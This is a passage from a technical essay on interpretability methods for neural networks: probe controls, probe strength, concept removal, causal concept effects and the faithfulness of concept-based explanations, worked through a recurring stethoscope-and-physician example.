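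This is good evidence that a network can recognise a class without first learning the parts that people would name. It is weaker evidence that the parts are inherently harder to learn. The class scores came from networks trained for those classes, whereas the concept scores came from linear classifiers on features from a network trained on ImageNet. Features from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results. A network trained on as many labelled bathtubs as bathrooms might learn to recognise bathtubs easily. The bird attributes also come from the collection in which Ribeiro and colleagues found many wrong labels.

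A concept with a low score on this scale may still be decodable. A random ranking would score about 0.3% in the first row of the table and 0.5% in the second, so the median concept scored well above chance in both. An object that looks simple to a person can therefore be hard to extract from a network, and a failed search is not enough to call the object complex.

### Controls against false success

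A search can also appear to succeed when the classifier has learned something other than the concept, or has learned the concept without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for language models that uses random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes its two steps for a probe that identifies parts of speech. The researcher first gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and then relabels all the texts accordingly. A probe has to memorise which tag belongs to which word. The difference between its two accuracies is its selectivity:

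selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Photographs need a different design, because most of them appear only once. If a researcher shuffled the labels among all the images, much as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does ten times with its probes' targets, accuracy on held-out images wouldn't measure how easily a probe memorises. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new photographs, so every probe should score about 50%. A higher score would point to a mistake, such as including held-out images in the training set.

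A closer equivalent gives all photographs of the same person one random label. If the same people appear in the training and held-out images, a probe can succeed by recognising them. A probe that scores 85% for stethoscopes and 80% for these random labels may have learned mainly who is in the picture.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, where positions in a chain of reasoning take the place of people. It adds a second control that shuffles the real labels within each position. Applied to photographs, this control would test whether the probe can distinguish a physician wearing a stethoscope from the same physician without one.

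Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can give the wrong impression of a probe. High selectivity is often taken as proof that the activations encode the property, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains it this way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Activations that identify the word "walk" also contain what a probe needs to look up its random tag, so high accuracy on random tags can partly reflect the activations.

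An untrained network of the same shape controls for the effect of training, and Hermann and Lampinen used one as the baseline in their experiments. Pálsson and Björnsson describe such a network as a lower bound for judging a probe's accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues included one in their study of grammatical structure, and their probe could extract most of that structure from the trained models but not from the untrained one.

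When the classifier attached to the first layer has the same shape as the rest of the network, the trained and untrained networks differ only in the first filters and the starting weights. If both give the same accuracy for stethoscopes, success shows that the architecture can learn the concept, but the original training made no measurable difference. The comparison is more useful closer to the output, where more of the original network stays fixed.

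Comparing a probe on a layer with a classifier trained on raw pixels shows how much the layers contribute. If the pixels do as well as the layer, the network has not made the concept any easier to decode. Ribeiro and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the pixels for the concepts in each of their datasets, using balanced sets for which chance is 50%. Accuracy was 84% for traffic signs, between 58% and 63% for the other real photographs, and 52% for the artificial trains. A linear probe with 85% accuracy at some layer would therefore be barely better than the pixels for traffic signs but much better for the trains.

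### The dispute over probe strength

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang favour simple ones. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. The neural networks were better at predicting which words in a sentence depend on one another, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective while losing only a little accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, often didn't make them more selective.

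Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, favour strong probes. They want to estimate how much information the activations contain, so they think a probe should be as complex as necessary to extract all of it. They also argue that the activations of language models such as BERT contain as much information about a property as the original sentence. If so, an ideal probe would give the same result at every layer, and comparing layers would be useful only if the probe were limited in some way.

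The dispute is partly about which control to use. A researcher can replace the labels with random ones, as Hewitt and Liang do, or replace the activations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two are equivalent as long as the replacement is random, and reports experiments that support this. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to measure if the information is there, using strong probes, or how easy it is to extract, using simple ones.

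A strong probe's failure is in principle more informative than a weak probe's, because it rules out more ways of representing the concept. Its success reveals less about the network, since the probe may have computed most of the concept itself. But strong probes need more training images, so in practice their failure on 60 photographs may reveal very little.

Pálsson and Björnsson designed an experiment that can show when a probe misses information a layer contains. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on chess positions. The network compresses 768 input values into a layer of 32 units. If the output still shows a white queen on its starting square, that information must have passed through the narrow layer, so a probe that can't find it there has missed it. According to Ribeiro and colleagues' summary, probes performed worse at the most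 compressed layer, especially linear probes. Accuracy near 50% from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a layer lacks the information.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, suggest polynomial probes as a middle course. Two networks can give identical outputs even though their last hidden layers use different coordinates, and a probe's success shouldn't depend on this arbitrary choice. Lee and Kondor prove that, among probe families that have a limited number of free parameters and whose scores can be added and scaled, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree-2 probes can also multiply pairs of activations, so they can detect the exclusive-or of two inputs as a + b − 2ab, which a linear probe can't.

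A full degree-2 probe on the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50's last hidden layer would have about 2.1 million weights. Lee and Kondor use a restricted version that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part, which would need only about 6,100 weights. On one grammatical task in language models, it beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It is not known whether it would recover many concepts from image networks, and their argument about coordinates covers only the last hidden layer. Still, the probe takes little compute to try before retraining a copy of the network.

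### What each pattern of failure supports

Suppose a linear probe at the last hidden layer scores 52% for stethoscopes on 400 held-out images, and a network-shaped classifier one block earlier scores 85% on the same images. These results show at most that the last block could extract the concept from its input, but its output does not let the final linear layer separate stethoscopes from these negatives to any useful degree. The 85% score makes many other explanations unlikely, because it required reasonably consistent labels, enough detail in the shrunken images, and enough examples for the larger classifier to learn from. With more images, a linear probe might still find a faint trace of the concept at the last hidden layer. Photographs unlike the training images could also disturb the last block more than the earlier ones, so the researcher should repeat the test with images similar to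 those used in training. The researcher can attribute the loss to training only if the drop is also larger than in an untrained copy of the network.

If linear probes fail at every layer, and the tests in the table reveal no other cause, the researcher can conclude that no tested layer represents the concept in a form that a linear probe can learn from these examples. The network's final linear layer probably can't separate the concept either, but the layers before it may extract what the probes missed. Ribeiro and colleagues left out the first three stages of their ResNets because those activations did not yet seem to capture the concepts. Their probes were linear models, decision trees and small neural networks, so a probe that copied the network's remaining layers might have succeeded on those early stages.

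If a network-shaped classifier fails at every layer, the researcher can report that the architecture, with its first layer fixed, did not learn the concept from these images with this training procedure. A failed search with 60 images supports only the conclusion "not learned from 60 images". Calling the concept too complex for the architecture would require a learning curve that stays flat over thousands of well-labelled images, repeated runs with different settings, and a larger network that learns the concept from the same shrunken photographs.

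## Does being decodable tell us whether a concept influences the output?

A researcher who looks for "stethoscope" in the job-title network usually wants to know whether stethoscopes affect its predictions. Finding the concept isn't enough to safely conclude that the network uses it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that a concept cannot have influenced the predicted class if a network-shaped classifier fails to detect it, but that conclusion isn't safe either.

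### Influence without decodability

Suppose two concepts, C and D, appear independently, each in half of the images, and the class T is their exclusive-or. Suppose also that the last hidden layer keeps only T.

| C | D | T | T after switching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C is present in half of the images with T = 1 and in half of those with T = 0. The last hidden layer therefore contains no information about C, and no classifier trained on it can detect C with better than 50% accuracy. Yet adding or removing C changes the class of every image. The argument fails because C influences the class before the inspected layer, when the network combines it with D.

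Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also give exclusive-or as a reason to explain a class with a decision tree that combines several concepts. But they include a concept in the tree only if its classifier is accurate at the inspected layer, so they would leave out both C and D at this last hidden layer.

Such exact cancellation is probably rare in trained image networks. If D appeared in 30% of the images instead of half, guessing that C equals T would be right 70% of the time. If D appeared in none of the concept images, the guess would always be right.

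Their stethoscope example doesn't depend on such a balance. If the last hidden layer has merged stethoscopes with other medical instruments, searching that layer for stethoscopes fails when the negative examples show those other instruments. But adding a stethoscope to a photograph with no other medical instrument still activates the merged "medical instrument" representation, which can raise the physician score.

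Once the network has merged a concept with something else, later layers cannot respond to the two separately. For example, if the layer represents a stethoscope and a syringe identically, swapping one for the other cannot change the predicted job.

A failed search is also evidence that the concept and the class score have no simple association in the concept images. The original class score comes from a network with the same structure as the concept classifier, so the search could have found it. If no classifier with that structure can separate the positive images from the negative ones, no cut-off on the class score can either. However, a concept can strongly influence the score without such an association, as in exclusive-or.

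### Decodable concepts that the task does not need

Early layers are close to the pixels, so they can contain a lot of information that the network never uses. The most direct evidence on unused information comes from models of text. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

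In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. In another, every subject was singular, and in a third, every object was singular. The comparison encoders trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. The table gives the results for one recurrent encoder, with chance at 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy after training with the property held constant |
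|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In the other encoders, the two kinds of training differed by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the same encoder started with random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Image networks can inherit concepts similarly, because many start from weights trained on ImageNet. A job-title network that starts from these weights might still encode "stethoscope", an ImageNet class, without using it.

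Training also puts little pressure on an encoder to remove a property that never varies. Ravichander and colleagues therefore ran an artificial test with an irrelevant property that did vary. The encoder had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, contained a "c". Probes detected the "c" well above chance. They were less accurate on smaller encoders, although those performed the task equally well.

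These experiments show that the task did not require the properties, but the encoders may still have been sensitive to them. For example, an encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. Testing this requires changing the property and observing how the model responds.

### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from a language model's activations and measure how much worse the model becomes at its task. They train a linear probe for the property, with weights w scaled to length one, and subtract the part of the activations z that lies along w:

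z′ = z − (w·z)w

The probe can no longer extract the property from z′. A new probe may still find it along another direction, so they repeat the procedure until linear probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The model then predicts words from the altered activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows four of their six properties.

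| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

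Probes could easily detect where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from removal. However, six properties is a small sample, and the comparison is rough because the procedure removed anywhere from 22 to 738 directions.

Word prediction was so accurate here because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the kind of input.

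### Why removal can damage something else

A drop in accuracy after removing a concept doesn't prove that the network used it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can pick up other features even when the concept and the main task occupy separate activations and the concept's own activations are enough to classify every example perfectly. The probe will still put weight on the task's activations if these also predict the concept among the examples nearest to its boundary. This weight moves the boundary further from those examples, which the training method rewards.

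Suppose one activation is 1 for a white coat and −1 for none, and another does the same for a stethoscope. The physician score equals the coat activation, so stethoscopes don't affect it. Most people with stethoscopes also wear coats, and the stethoscope probe has learned weights of 0.6 for the coat activation and 0.8 for the stethoscope activation. The probe still correctly identifies whether a stethoscope is present in all four combinations.

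| Photograph | Activations before removal (coat, stethoscope) | Activations after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Coat and stethoscope | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Coat only | (1, −1) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Stethoscope only | (−1, 1) | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |

Before the removal, everyone in a coat had a physician score of 1. Afterwards, people in coats score 1.12 without a stethoscope and 0.16 with one. If the threshold for predicting "physician" is 0.5, the network now misses every physician who wears both. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on stethoscopes.

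Kumar and colleagues report the same problem in experiments on text and artificial data. Removing the concept also destroyed information needed for the task. This loss grew as the concept and the task became more strongly correlated, until the classifier did no better than chance. Classifiers that had not used the concept either began to use it or became less accurate.

Elazar and colleagues check for collateral damage. They give the model the true label of the removed property as an extra input, retrain the final step, and see whether accuracy recovers. For parts of speech, it rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. However, the coat example would also pass this check. The altered coat activation equals 0.64 times the coat value minus 0.48 times the stethoscope value, so a retrained layer with access to the stethoscope value can recover the coat value exactly. Recovered accuracy therefore doesn't show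 that the original network used the property.

The error described by Kumar and colleagues makes an unused concept look used. Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt word prediction, even though the removal may have taken away more than intended, so this result is more trustworthy than the one for parts of speech. But it applies only to the last step of the network, and BERT may well have used phrase boundaries earlier.

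### Changing the concept in the image

With photographs, a researcher can often change the concept itself. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the network's output for image I. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept while leaving everything else as it is. This differs from comparing photographs that happen to have the concept with photographs that don't, since these may also differ in coats, rooms and lighting.

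Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could make this change exactly. In one, the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They varied how strongly the concept correlated with one of the classes.

| Task | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | TCAV score |
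|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Horizontal or vertical bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, but colour would seem to matter judging by the TCAV score. The third row is a less clear failure because TCAV measures how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much. Goyal and colleagues picked bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the networks learned to ignore the pasted object. A concept can therefore be a good cue in the training images but have no influence if the network has an easier way to tell the classes apart.

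CaCE assumes that a researcher can change one concept and keep the others fixed, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Editing a photograph can also introduce unintended changes, since a pasted stethoscope might cover a name badge or leave a visible edge. Pasting a lanyard of similar size onto the same photographs would show how much of the effect comes from the pasting. Replacing the stethoscope with a syringe would show whether the network responds specifically to stethoscopes or to any medical instrument.

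If no one can edit the images directly, a generative model can produce pairs that differ in the concept. Goyal and colleagues tried this in two ways. For the last row of the table, where the true value is 0.69, generating both images from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, while generating only the counterpart to a real photograph gave 0.35. The generator learns from the same correlated images as the network, so it may also change things that usually accompany the concept.

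The average can also hide an influence. In the exclusive-or network, adding C raises the output from 0 to 1 when D is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 when D is present. These changes cancel, so CaCE is zero even though every image changes class. Averaging the absolute size of each change gives 1.

### Changing the activations at one layer

Editing an image measures the concept's effect through the whole network, so it involves no choice of layer. To find out what happens from a particular layer onward, a researcher can leave the image alone and alter the activations there. Let a be the activations for an image, v the concept vector, and h the remaining layers. The effect of a step of size ε is

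h(a + εv) − h(a)

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) measures whether a concept reflects a model's inner workings by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. It describes two common changes, a very small step that increases the concept and an ablation that removes all information about it. An ablation can reveal effects that a small step misses. For example, if a stethoscope's signal affects the output only up to some level, a small increase above that level has no effect, but removing the signal can. However, an ablation also changes the activations more, so the result may be less realistic.

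Both changes assume that v represents only the concept. In the coat example, a step along the probe's direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the physician score by 0.6 times the step's size, even though the score does not depend on the stethoscope activation. The network does respond to the change, but only because the step also increases the coat activation.

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion about whether a concept influences the output. In the exclusive-or network, an earlier layer might have separate units for C and D, and switching the unit for C would change the class of every image. At the last hidden layer, the average activations with and without C are identical, so their difference is zero and gives no direction in which to move the activations.

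Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time and found that the effect differed greatly between layers. When the word to be predicted was hidden, the removal hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could detect parts of speech accurately only toward the last layers. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, and the removal hurt most at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than removing random directions did. Comparing probe accuracy across layers would not have identified these layers.

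Later layers can also recover a concept that was removed from an earlier layer. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can make the remaining information linearly decodable again. A small effect at an early layer may therefore mean that the removal was incomplete. In DenseNets, layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, so editing one layer's output leaves other copies of the concept intact.

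Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that tests that delete concepts are unreliable for two reasons. First, it is unclear what value an activation should take when a concept is absent, since setting it to zero may leave part of the concept in place or disturb other concepts. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces, and a nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on them. The second problem is milder at the last hidden layer because the class scores are a linear function of the activations, but the first remains.

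One proposed test of an explanation is whether it reproduces the network's output. The measure adds up the concepts in an image, weighted by their stated importance, and compares the resulting scores with the network's actual scores for every class. Replacing the importance values, and then the concepts too, with random ones made the results worse. Two earlier measures failed this check, and one of them still gave a perfect score when the importance values were random.

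Kumar and Ahuja then applied their measure to seven methods that discover concepts automatically, and judged none of them faithful. On a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects, explanations from even the best method, a sparse autoencoder, assigned about a fifth of the total probability to the wrong classes on average. Another method picked the network's top class 99.7% of the time but misplaced 38% of the probability. An explanation can therefore predict the network's decision almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the network scores the other classes.

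The benchmark tested only the last hidden layer, used five concepts per class in its main comparison, and did not include concepts defined by labelled examples. It provides little evidence about a carefully trained stethoscope vector, but it shows that published importance values can be badly wrong even at the layer where influence is easiest to calculate.

### Are the relation scores causal?

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's four relation scores, such as "necessary" and "sufficient", compare two classifiers' outputs over a sample of images. They measure only an association in that sample, because the calculation doesn't change the concept. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili nevertheless present the scores as measures of the causal relations a network has learned, and criticise earlier methods for capturing only correlation.

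Suppose a network predicts "physician" for everyone in a white coat and no one else, ignoring stethoscopes. Half of the people in the sample wear white coats, and 90% of them have a stethoscope, compared with 10% of the others. Then 90% of the predicted physicians have a stethoscope, and 90% of the people without one receive another job title. If the concept classifier is accurate and both outputs are confident, "stethoscope" scores 0.9 as necessary for "physician", although removing every stethoscope would not change any prediction. If stethoscopes were equally common with and without coats, the score would be 0.5, which here means no relation.

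Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili advise using a sample that resembles the images the network is likely to receive. They warn, for example, against filling it with images of physicians who wear stethoscopes while repairing cars in a garage. This is sensible if the scores are meant to describe the network's usual behaviour. But if the scores are meant to show whether the concept influences the output, the unusual images are the useful ones, because they separate the stethoscope from the things that normally accompany it.

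The earlier score of 0.96, for the caption "cat" as negative necessary for the class "dog", comes from a sample of dogs and cats with either caption, so the caption varied independently of the animal. If the network had relied only on the animal and the concept classifier only on the caption, the score would have been about 0.5.

The result is good evidence that the captions influenced the network, but the concept classifier may also have responded to the animals, as in the test at the third layer. The researchers had added the captions, so they could have used the known captions instead of the classifier's output. They could also have compared the dog score for each photograph under both captions, which is what CaCE measures. They object that CaCE needs highly controllable data or a very accurate generative model. That objection is fair for many concepts, but the researchers already controlled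 the captions, and pasting a stethoscope into a photograph is not especially difficult.

Even when the concept varies independently, the scores may not reveal its influence. In the exclusive-or example, C varies independently of D, yet all four scores are 0.5 even with a perfect concept classifier. Scoring the images that contain D separately from those that don't would reveal the pattern. C is necessary and sufficient for the class in images without D, and the absence of C is necessary and sufficient in images with D. A decision tree that includes both concepts could represent this, provided the researcher takes them from a layer where the network has not yet combined them.
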